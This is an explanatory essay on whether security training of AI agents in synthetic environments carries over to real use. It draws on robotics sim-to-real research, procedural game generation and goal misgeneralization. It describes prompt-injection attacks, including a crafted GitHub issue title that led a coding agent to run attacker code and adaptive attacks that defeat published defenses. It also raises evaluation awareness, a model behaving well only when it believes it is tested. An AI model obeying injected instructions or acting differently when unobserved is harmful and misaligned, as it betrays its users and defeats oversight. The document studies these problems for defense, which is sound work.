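# Does training AI systems in varied synthetic environments make them secure in real use?

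## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it, for example, search a mailbox, run a command or fill in a web form. Developers increasingly train agents in synthetic environments, which are imitations of offices, websites or computers generated by a program or another model. Some of this training concerns security and rewards the agent for finishing its user's task despite hostile text in the environment. Developers hope that training in enough different environments will also make the agent resist attacks in real use. Roboticists have had a similar hope in moving controllers from simulators to real machines since the 1990s, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field.

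*Agent-World* (2026), a project that synthesizes training environments, includes a mailbox of 2,000 generated messages with folders, bodies, spam labels and attachment names, which an agent explores through tools that read files. A developer could generate thousands of such inboxes, with new senders, tasks and malicious messages in each, and train an email agent until it rarely misbehaves. Once a customer connects the agent to a real inbox, anyone who knows the address can write to it. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest built around a simulated email assistant, attackers knew which defenses they faced. An attacker won only if the assistant retrieved the message, the defenses failed to detect it, and the assistant then made the right tool call. The *Agent-World* mailbox also differs from a real one because its tools can only read, so no attack in it could make the agent send anything.

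### What an environment consists of

An environment has a hidden state, which the agent observes only in part. When the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. In this model, a policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed and done so far to probabilities over its next action. For a language-model agent, the trained network is the policy. According to the paper, developers use simulated environments because real ones are costly and risky, contain private data, and cannot be rerun exactly.

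In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a closely related model to compare robots and language-model agents by what the agent observes, what it can do, how the world responds (the "transition") and what earns reward.

| Part | For a robot | For a language-model agent | Where reality departs from the agent's simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera images, sensor readings | User requests, tool descriptions, tool results | Typos, irrelevant text, requests in other languages |
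| Action | Motor commands | Calls to tools | Overlapping tools with similar or identical names |
| Transition | Physics: how bodies move, touch and slip | What a tool returns after a call | Timeouts, partial failures, incomplete data |
| Reward | A score for the movement or task | A score for the finished task | Delay and cost, which a score for accuracy leaves out |

Their worked example is about observation. In a study they cite, GPT-5 made faulty tool calls on 13.5% of English requests and 28.5% of Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next did so on 5.5% and 46.5%. The models often interpreted the request correctly and picked the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool expected English.

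A malicious email reaches the agent as an observation, just as a typo does, but an attacker sends it deliberately and can send more if the agent handles it badly. Most of the departures in the table are accidents, and their frequency does not depend on how well the agent handles them. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), which deals with agents that defend computer networks, emphasizes that simulated users and attackers have a large effect on the gap, depending on how realistically they behave.

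### The reality gap and the ways to shrink it

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the drop in a policy's performance between simulation and the real setting. Liu and colleagues write it as

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where π is the policy, and ψₛ and ψᵣ are the same measure taken in simulation and in reality. An email agent that completes 95% of its tasks in generated inboxes and 80% in real ones has a gap of 15 points.

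Terms for this drop in performance vary. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) call it the "performance gap" and reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments. The distinction is useful because the size of one gap doesn't determine the size of the other. A simulator can be wrong in many respects without hurting real performance if the policy is robust to those differences, and Aljalbout and colleagues argue that an exact copy is neither achievable nor necessary. A policy can also score very well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, then fail on the real robot.

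A small gap does not mean good performance either. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy acting at random does equally badly in training and in testing, and so has a gap of zero. Similarly, an email agent that refuses to open any message resists every malicious email but is useless. Any measure of how many attacks an agent resists therefore needs to be reported with how much of its work it completes.

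Evaluation awareness is a further complication with language models. The term refers to a model's ability to tell, or its belief, that it is in a test or simulation. If a model behaves well only because it believes it is being tested, making the simulated tool errors more realistic will not make it behave equally well in real use.

One way to shrink the gap is to make the simulator more accurate. In system identification, engineers run experiments on the real system and adjust the simulator's parameters until its predictions fit the results. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests locating the misfit by replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware, comparing sensor readings for matched states, and checking whether episodes counted as successes were physically successful. *Agent-World* did something similar, though more modest, for its mailbox by drawing on statistics from the Enron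 spam collection, a large public set of emails.

Domain randomization trains one policy across many randomly varied simulators instead of trying to make a single simulator accurate. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, review methods that vary masses, friction, motor delays, sensor noise and colors so that the policy cannot rely on the peculiarities of one simulator. They trace the idea to the Monte Carlo method of the 1940s, which computes results by repeated random sampling. Arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot came in 1995, when Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to the sensors and motors during training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to tool-using agents by training them on noisy text, distractor tools, misleading descriptions and temporary errors. The rationale is that the wider the range of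 training conditions, the less likely the real setting is to fall outside it, and under suitable assumptions theorists can put a bound on the loss that remains.

Procedural generation means producing many environments automatically, from rules, random choices or a model, instead of building each by hand. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) generates interactive tools, and tasks that combine several of them. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for every step, from generating the environments to validating them, and produced 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. Training on the resulting tasks improved models' scores on several tool-use benchmarks, including some with real interfaces. The higher scores show greater competence but don't establish whether the models are more secure.

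The number of environments is also a poor measure of their variety. The axes of variation matter more. These are the properties that the generator changes between environments, such as the tools, the attack wording or the place where the attack enters. If the malicious text is always in the message body, even ten thousand inboxes don't vary where the attack enters. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking the correctness of generated environments are well established, while methods for checking their diversity and fidelity remain under-researched.

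### Fixed attacks and attacks that respond

A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an AI agent reads, meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, calls such attacks "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) traces them to an old computer security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. The model receives both as a single input.

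*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a real incident in which an attacker opened an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and gave it a specially crafted title. A coding agent read the title and then executed the attacker's code. The paper defines the problem narrowly, as one in which the developer tells the agent which inputs to trust and the agent should follow no instructions from the others. This leaves out cases where an agent must work out from context whom to trust, which are probably common in an ordinary inbox.

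The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It means little without the number of attempts allowed, and it depends heavily on the kind of attack. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack in response to how the defended system behaves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses. For most of these defenses, the reported attack success rate had been near zero, but the adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

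The same distinction applies to adversarial training, which is training a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Chen and colleagues discuss Meta-SecAlign, a defended model whose developers trained it on injections built from a fixed template. Static attacks succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, while the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

### Three objectives

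A developer who wants a secure agent may have any of three goals, which the formulas help distinguish. Let J(π, ξ) measure how well policy π performs in environment ξ, for example the share of runs in which the email agent finishes its task and ignores the injection.

Average performance over generated environments:
E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from the generator's distribution p

Performance in the worst environment of a set:
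min J(π, ξ), over every ξ in the set Ξ

Performance against an attacker who responds to the trained policy:
J(π, ξ*), where ξ* = A(π, k) is the environment that attacker A arrives at after k tries against π

Domain randomization, as Muratore and colleagues formulate it, maximizes average performance across the generated environments. A high average can hide consistent failure in a few of them. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 inboxes, and the agent is safe in 990 but fails every time in the other ten, where the malicious message poses as a calendar invitation. The agent's average is 99%, but its worst case is zero. An attacker who discovers the pattern will send only calendar invitations. The 99% then no longer describes how often the agent is safe, because the attacker decides how often each kind of message arrives.

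The developer can retrain until the agent is safe in all 1,000 inboxes. The agent's worst-case result on that set is then perfect, but if the generator never makes messages disguised as delivery failure notices, the agent may still obey one. The worst-case and adaptive objectives would be equal if the attacker had to choose from Ξ and searched it perfectly. Real attackers can go outside Ξ. They also have limited time, money and skill, so they may miss the worst case inside it, which is why the formula includes the number of tries k.

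In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) show the same weakness of averages in a navigation task. Obstacles placed at random seldom line up into walls, so an agent trained among them does not learn to get through a maze. Training on the worst case also has a problem, because an adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails will put the goal where no agent could reach it, which makes the maze useless for training. They instead reward the adversary for regret, the margin by which a second agent outperforms the first in the same maze, so the adversary gets no reward for a maze that defeats both. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar check to web agents. Their adversary gets credit only if its injection causes a failure in a run that had succeeded without it.

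### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For an agent that fails against 1% of attempts, that chance is just under 10% over 10 attempts, about 63% over 100, and more than 99% over 500. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the agent would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

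This calculation assumes for simplicity that attempts are independent. Suppose instead that one inbox in a hundred is always vulnerable and the rest never are. Then 100 identical attempts on a single randomly chosen inbox succeed with probability 1%, the same as one attempt, whereas an attacker who writes once to each of 100 randomly chosen inboxes still has a 63% chance of at least one success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out the general case. The formula holds for any one target, but p differs between targets, and the hard ones hold down the average success rate, so it rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts from the average p. CAISI's test fits this pattern. The average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25 attempts, whereas independent attempts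 at 57% would have given practically 100%.

Other kinds of dependence favor the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the next try, which the formula doesn't account for. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for one model, the success rate on user tasks they had set aside rose from 11%, for the strongest existing attack, to 81%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) also describes families of "universal" attacks that often worked across different scenarios and models, so one discovery can compromise many inboxes at once. The 63% is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly small rates add up, not as a forecast, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

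### What "it transfers" can mean

The weakest claim is that security carries over to new environments from the same generator. Researchers check this with a held-out test, which uses environments or attacks that they kept out of training. Procgen, a suite of video games with generated levels, is the template for this kind of test. In the usual procedure, as Kirk and colleagues describe it, a policy trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. The new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. Kirk and colleagues class the step from simulation to reality as a different problem, because the test conditions then come from a different distribution.

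A stronger claim is that security carries over to a benchmark that other people built with their own tools, tasks and attacks. AgentDojo, a common choice from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates office, travel, chat and banking settings. Passing it rules out that the agent has only learned patterns specific to its own training generator. If the benchmark's attacks are static, though, an agent that passes could still collapse as Meta-SecAlign did. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive attack inside AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per task. It succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their own model, which they had trained on stronger attacks, and on 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

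The strongest claim is that security holds against real attackers, people with their own aims who pick their targets and keep changing their methods. Evidence for this claim is harder to find, and results about competence are easily mistaken for it. Hashmi and colleagues trained a web agent inside a world model, a neural network that predicts the next page after each click. After the first stage of training, which involved no attacks, the share of forms the agent submitted correctly in a real browser rose from 25.56% to 44.44%. The full training also raised the share of tasks it completed under attack by Kimi-K3, a strong model that was not used in the training, from 23.00% to 30.72%, but they measured this improvement only inside the world model.

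## Robot hands trained in randomized simulators

Robotics experiments measure transfer more directly than most because roboticists can run the same policy in a simulator and on a real machine and count its successes in each. Early experiments were modest. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using mathematical models with parameters they had determined by experiment. They then used artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly keeps the best controllers and alters them at random, to produce small networks that avoided obstacles or steered toward light. The networks behaved much the same on the real Khepera, especially when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. This kind of evolution needs hundreds of thousands of trials, far too many for a real robot, so Jakobi (1997),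 in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, set out conditions sufficient for an evolved controller to carry over from simulation to reality.

### Random images and random physics

Twenty years later, researchers began to randomize much more than noise. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam picture, using rendered images that were not meant to look realistic. For every image, their program changed the lights, the camera position, the number of irrelevant objects on the table, and the textures of the objects, table, floor and robot. Each texture was a flat color, a gradient or a checker pattern. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated ones. A robot arm that relied on the network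 picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Tobin and colleagues left out one kind of variation at a time to measure what each contributed. Accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 textures. Leaving irrelevant objects out of the training images barely changed the error for an object on its own (1.5 cm instead of 1.3 cm). On a cluttered table, however, the error rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, because varying the textures, lights and cameras had done little to prepare the network for clutter.

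*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to physics. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target, and each simulated episode began with new values for 95 parameters, including masses, friction, damping, the height of the table and the time between actions. The ranges were wide; each link of the arm could weigh between a quarter and four times its normal mass. The team did little to match the simulator to the real arm. Their policy, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of what it has observed and done, succeeded in 89% of 28 real attempts. A network without memory succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts, and one with neither memory nor randomization failed in all 10. With so few trials, the difference between 89% and 67% could be due to chance, but chance is a poor explanation for the complete failure without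 randomization.

Some parameters mattered much more than others. Keeping the time between actions constant in training lowered the success rate on the real arm from 89% to 29%. Leaving out sensor noise lowered it to 25%, but keeping link masses constant lowered it only to 64%. The figure of 95 parameters is therefore not very informative by itself.

### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI worked with a more difficult machine, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. They wanted it to turn a block in its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

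Even after the team calibrated it, the simulator was only a rough approximation. It turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand uses tendons, and it treated all surfaces in contact as rigid. The team added several groups of random variations. The program chose physical values at random at the start of each episode and kept them until the end, so the policy practiced in one consistent but slightly inaccurate simulation at a time. Noise and other disturbances could change from moment to moment. The team also trained policies with one group of variations, or all of them, left out.

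| Group of randomizations | What the program varied | Median targets reached by the real hand without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Block size (±5%), masses (±50%), friction (±30%), joint damping (0.3 to 3 times), motor gains, joint limits, gravity | 2 |
| Effects missing from the simulator | Delayed and imprecise commands, slack in the motors, tracking markers that briefly disappear, small random pushes on the block | 2 |
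| Observation noise | Errors in the measured positions of fingertips and block | 8.5 |
| All three | Everything above | 0 |

The policy trained with all the randomizations reached a median of 13 targets on the real hand and 50 in simulation. Its ten real trials ranged from 1 target to 50, so even this successful policy was erratic.

Observation noise appears to matter least in this table, probably because the laboratory's motion-capture system measured positions so accurately. The team also built a version that located the block with cameras, and for it they also randomized lighting, materials and camera positions. In that version, leaving out observation noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. How much each kind of variation helps therefore depends on the rest of the system.

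The team avoided some mismatches between the simulator and the real hand by withholding sensor readings from the policy. For example, the policy never received readings from the pressure sensors in the hand's fingertips, because they also depend on air pressure and temperature, which would have been hard to simulate.

### Automatic domain randomization

Andrychowicz and colleagues had chosen their ranges by hand, going back and forth between the simulator and the robot. A year later, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reported that the same policy's median fell from 13 to 2 after changes to the hardware. A new policy trained on the old ranges had a median of 1. The original policy had trained only in simulation, but people had tuned that simulation to one particular robot, and the tuning did not carry over when the robot was modified.

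Their replacement, automatic domain randomization (ADR), adjusts the ranges to the policy's performance. Each parameter i, such as the size of the block, has a range from a lower end Lᵢ to an upper end Uᵢ. ADR then works as follows:

1. Set both ends of every range to the value measured on the real robot, so that training begins in a single environment.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at one end of its range. Draw all the others at random from their own ranges.
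3. Run the policy in that environment and record how many targets it reaches.
4. After enough runs for that end of the range, average the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move the end inward.
5. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges, and return to step 2.

The team measured the overall width of the ranges by their entropy:

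H = (1/d) Σ log(Uᵢ − Lᵢ)

where d is the number of parameters. The unit is the nat per dimension, and an increase of 0.69 means that the ranges have, on average, doubled in width. By the end of training on the block, its size varied by about 16% in either direction, compared with 5% in 2018. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s² (on Earth it is about 9.8).

| Policy for turning the block | Entropy of its ranges | Median in simulation | Median on the real hand |
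|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | −0.348 at most | 50 | 1 |
| ADR, small | −0.881 | 15 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | −0.135 | 50 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 0.126 | 50 | 11.5 |
| ADR, extra large | 0.305 | 50 | 12.5 |
| ADR, largest | 0.393 | 50 | 42 |

Five of these six policies have a median equal to the maximum score in simulation, but their medians on the real hand range from 1 to 42. The simulated test used the hand-chosen ranges, so it tested the policy in the first row on the same conditions it had trained in. The fairest comparison is between that policy and "ADR, large", which trained for equally long with the same settings and did far better on the robot. The last two policies trained for longer and with more computing power, so wider ranges may not fully explain the median of 42.

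For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the policy only had to carry them out. The test was a sequence of 26 quarter turns, about as hard as the puzzle gets. Using sensors inside the cube that measured the angle of each face, the best policy completed at least half of the sequence in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it completed half in two trials and never finished. The policy with hand-chosen ranges never got halfway. Training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The experiment showed that a policy trained in simulation can do something this intricate on a real hand, but it did not show that the policy can do so reliably.

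### Measuring the robot

System identification means measuring the real robot to make its simulator more accurate. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors. In the standard simulator, the policy learned only a slow walk, and the real robot fell over at once. The team took a Minitaur apart, measured and weighed the pieces, and measured the friction in the motors. Two further corrections to the simulator proved essential.

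One correction concerned the motors. The simulator's motors stayed stable under settings that would make real ones oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced them with a model based on the equations of an ideal electric motor, but the real robot still often sank to the ground or failed to lift its feet. This happened because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises, so they added that curve to the model. The other correction was for delay, since the simulator carried out commands and returned sensor readings instantly. The team sent a brief pulse to a real motor and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the low-level controller and typically 15 to 19 for the computer that ran the policy. They then delayed the simulated policy's readings by the same amount.

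To test whether these corrections were needed, they trained controllers in the standard simulator, in the standard simulator with random pushes, and in the corrected simulator with random pushes. They then tried the best three of each kind on the robot. All did well in simulation, but only those from the corrected simulator did comparably well on the robot. Controllers failed if the simulator left out either the motor model or the delay.

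This seems to conflict with the result of Peng and colleagues, whose arm worked with hardly any calibration. The tasks differ, since a small timing error can make a galloping robot fall, while an arm pushing a puck can correct itself. But both studies point to the importance of simulating delay. Peng and colleagues varied the time between actions as a simple stand-in for delay, and their policy mostly failed without that variation. Tan and colleagues measured the delay and added it to their simulator. Random pushes didn't train the Minitaur's controllers to handle old sensor readings, just as random textures didn't train the network of Tobin and colleagues to handle clutter.

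With the corrected simulator, randomizing the physics and giving the policy less information each narrowed the gap further. Controllers that received only four readings, of the body's tilt and its rate of change, scored lower in simulation but higher on the robot than controllers that also received the motor angles. With the best combination, randomization and only those four readings, the robot kept its balance and trotted more than three meters in all nine real runs.

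### What each route costs

Measurement requires access to the real system and skilled labor, and its results go out of date as motors wear and batteries run down. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that repairs also often changed their robot hand. Engineers have to suspect an error before they can measure it. Developers face the same problems when they fit simulated users and tools to real ones for language-model agents.

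Randomization makes training take longer. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of actual time) without randomization and about 100 years (50 hours) with it. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies on wide ranges from the start, the policies learned more slowly the wider the ranges were. They suspect that a hard enough task would become impossible to learn this way. ADR avoids much of this problem by starting with narrow ranges.

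A policy may also become too cautious. Tan and colleagues tested their controllers in simulators with varied settings, including body inertia from 50% to 150% of the normal value. Controllers trained with randomization performed about the same throughout, but did worse on average than controllers trained without it, which could do very well near their training settings and badly elsewhere. A gait that is safe for every possible body is unlikely to be the best one for the actual body. Tan and colleagues therefore kept the ranges close to their measurements and widened them where they were less sure. They varied mass, which they had measured, by 20% either way, and inertia, which they had only estimated, by 50%. An email agent with the same problem might treat ordinary requests as attacks.

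ADR instead widens each range for as long as the policy performs well enough. After the initial calibration, it never checks whether the added environments resemble reality. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that trains a policy on one distribution of parameters, tests it in the target setting, uses the results to adjust the distribution, and repeats. For two simulated walking robots, this raised performance by an average of 102% and 80% over the initial distribution. However, the "real world" in these experiments was a second simulator, and the initial distribution was an untuned default, so the gains on a real robot over a carefully chosen range could be much smaller. On a real robot, every adjustment would also require new physical tests.

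### What theory can guarantee

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out conditions under which randomization provably succeeds. They treat the simulator as a set of Markov decision processes, one for each possible setting of unknown parameters such as friction. The processes share their states, actions and rewards, but differ in how the world responds to an action. The crucial assumption is that one process in the set, M\*, is the real world, although the developer doesn't know which. Ideal training then finds the policy with the highest average value over the whole set. Its gap is

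Gap(π) = V\*(M\*) − V^π(M\*)

where V\*(M\*) is the most that any policy could earn in the real world and V^π(M\*) is what policy π earns there. Unlike the reality gap, this measure compares two policies in the same world, so a policy that acts at random does badly on it.

Suppose the set contains M processes, and some policy loses at most C points in each of them compared with the best policy for that process. Its losses over the whole set then add up to at most M × C. The policy from ideal training has the highest average score, so its losses can't add up to more. No loss is negative, so even if all of them fell on the real world, the gap would be at most M × C. The last step is to find one policy with a small C, and for this the paper constructs policies that learn about the process they are in while acting.

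How small the gap becomes depends on how easily a policy can tell the processes apart. If any two of them differ clearly in at least one situation, the gap grows only as a power of the logarithm of H, the number of steps in an episode. Without that condition the bound is

Gap = O(D √(M³ H log(MH)))

where D limits how many steps it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. The gap then grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. This is encouraging but of little numerical use. With 100 processes, and ignoring the unstated constant, the bound exceeds the worst possible loss until episodes run well past a million steps.

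Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so no draw matches reality exactly. The bound for this case requires the policy to get similar results in nearby processes, and its main term is divided by the probability of drawing a process close to the real one. This probability helps explain why the choice of range matters so much. There is no guarantee if the range excludes the real values, because the probability is then zero. A range that is far too wide makes the probability tiny and the guarantee weak. For example, the main term is ten times larger when near-real settings come up once in a thousand draws than when they come up once in a hundred.

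### Why memory helps

If the wires to a motor are reversed in half the simulators, a policy that sees only the arm's current position can't tell whether it is in one of them. In either the normal simulators or the reversed ones, it will send the arm the wrong way at least half the time for the whole episode. A policy with memory can send one command, see which way the arm moves and act correctly from then on. Chen and colleagues accordingly find that without memory, the worst-case loss stays proportional to the length of the episode.

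The robot hand fits this account. On the real hand, policies with memory reached a median of 13 targets, while those without it reached 3 or 3.5. Without randomization, the two kinds had learned equally well in simulation. After five seconds with a simulated block, researchers could tell from the policy's memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Akkaya and colleagues found that in simulation their policy took about 1.6 seconds longer for its first flip of the Rubik's cube than for later ones, and that erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again. The policy had in effect learned to do system identification while it worked. Language models can also infer things about their surroundings from what they observe, including that they are in a simulation.

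### When reality lies outside the range

Reality can fall outside the training set because a parameter's real value is beyond its simulated range, or because the simulator has no parameter for that feature. ADR helps only with the first problem, since it can widen ranges but can't add parameters. The edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole in the real hand, and the simulated hand had no screw holes. The team also tried a ball, which the hand could turn only a few times in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized any parameters related to rolling.

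Even so, policies sometimes coped with conditions that nobody had simulated. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, and the arm still succeeded in 91% of attempts. The Rubik's cube policy kept turning the cube when the team put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, although they did not measure how much worse it did. This is probably because a new condition can affect the policy in ways it has already met in training. The packet changed how the puck slid, and the policy had trained with friction that varied fiftyfold. The requirement that reality lie within the simulated range is therefore best applied to a condition's effects on the policy. Varying friction, for example, would not reproduce the effects of a motor that responds late.

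### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Roboticists still use both routes, often together. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) identifies motors as a dominant source of modeling error and describes how researchers moved from equations like those of Tan and colleagues to neural networks that learn a motor's behavior. It also reports that training in a simulator with soft ground, from beach sand to asphalt, produced better walking on similar real terrain than training with rigid ground. Work on measurement continues in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) and *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026). ADR seems to have become a standard tool. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a paper about how a simulated hand explores possible movements, uses ADR as part of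 its training setup to widen the ranges of sensor noise, delays and physical properties as the policy improves.

None of these robots faced an opponent. Some roboticists have trained a second network to disturb a robot where it is weakest, but Akkaya and colleagues generated disturbances with networks that had random, untrained weights, and their policies still transferred. That was probably enough because physical conditions do not adapt to a policy's weak points. A robot's failures do not move a screw hole or make a table more slippery. The puck-pushing arm's 89% success rate is an average over conditions that were not chosen to make it fail.

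## Game agents trained on generated levels

Researchers can generate as many training environments as they like in a video game and measure how many an agent needs. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past chasms, saws and moving enemies. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward.

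A program builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes all of the program's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. The program picks one of three difficulty settings, then the number of sections, the length and height of each section, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion seeds, which makes it easy to keep training and test levels apart. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, for the same number of steps each time. They then tested every agent on new levels. These are the results for the better of their two networks:

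| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 33 |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 19 |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 7 |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 2 |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | under 1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | none |

An agent can memorize what to do in 100 levels, but with thousands it probably does better by learning to jump over a chasm wherever one appears. The number of levels needed depends on the game and the network. In a maze game, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only with about 128,000 training mazes.

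Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. In many of the games, adding levels to an already large training set also improved scores on the training levels, perhaps because easy levels taught skills that the hard ones required. The team also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, as many older benchmarks do. Most agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

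All these tests use new levels from the same generator, which is the weakest kind of transfer. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that training on generated levels stops agents from overfitting to particular levels, but they can then overfit to the generator. The CoinRun generator, for example, always puts the coin at the far right.

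### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) tested what agents learn from such levels. The agents trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels, ten times as many as any Procgen game had needed to close the gap. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, during training, but in the test it was at a random place the agent could reach.

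The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Testing only whether the agents could finish the level would not have revealed the failure.

An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so the raw score can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A policy that chose at random between running right, jumping right and dropping right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have led by 3.63 percentage points only because it was better at staying alive.

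The agent might have learned to run to the wall instead of to the right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and ran straight through it every time.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets in which some levels had a randomly placed coin. Moving the coin in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the failure much rarer, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere. However, when Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region around one corner of a maze, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

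### The number of levels and what varies between them

CoinRun's generator varies the layout, crates and obstacles independently, so agents learn to cope with new combinations. But it always puts the coin at the right end of the level. "Get the coin" and "run right" therefore earn the same reward in every training level, and training on more such levels would not favor one over the other.

The same thing can happen with an email agent. Suppose the agent must set aside messages that contain hidden instructions and process the rest, and that the generator always puts hidden instructions in messages from outside the company and never in messages from colleagues.

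| Inbox | User's task | Sender | Hidden instructions? | Rule A: set aside messages with hidden instructions | Rule B: set aside messages from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight | Outsider | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Pay an invoice | Colleague | No | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Summarize a contract | Outsider | Yes | Correct | Correct |
| 4 | Arrange a meeting | Colleague | No | Correct | Correct |
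| Never generated | Pay an invoice | Colleague, from a hijacked account | Yes | Correct | Wrong: processes the attack |
| Never generated | Book a flight | Outsider, a real customer | No | Correct | Wrong: ignores the customer |

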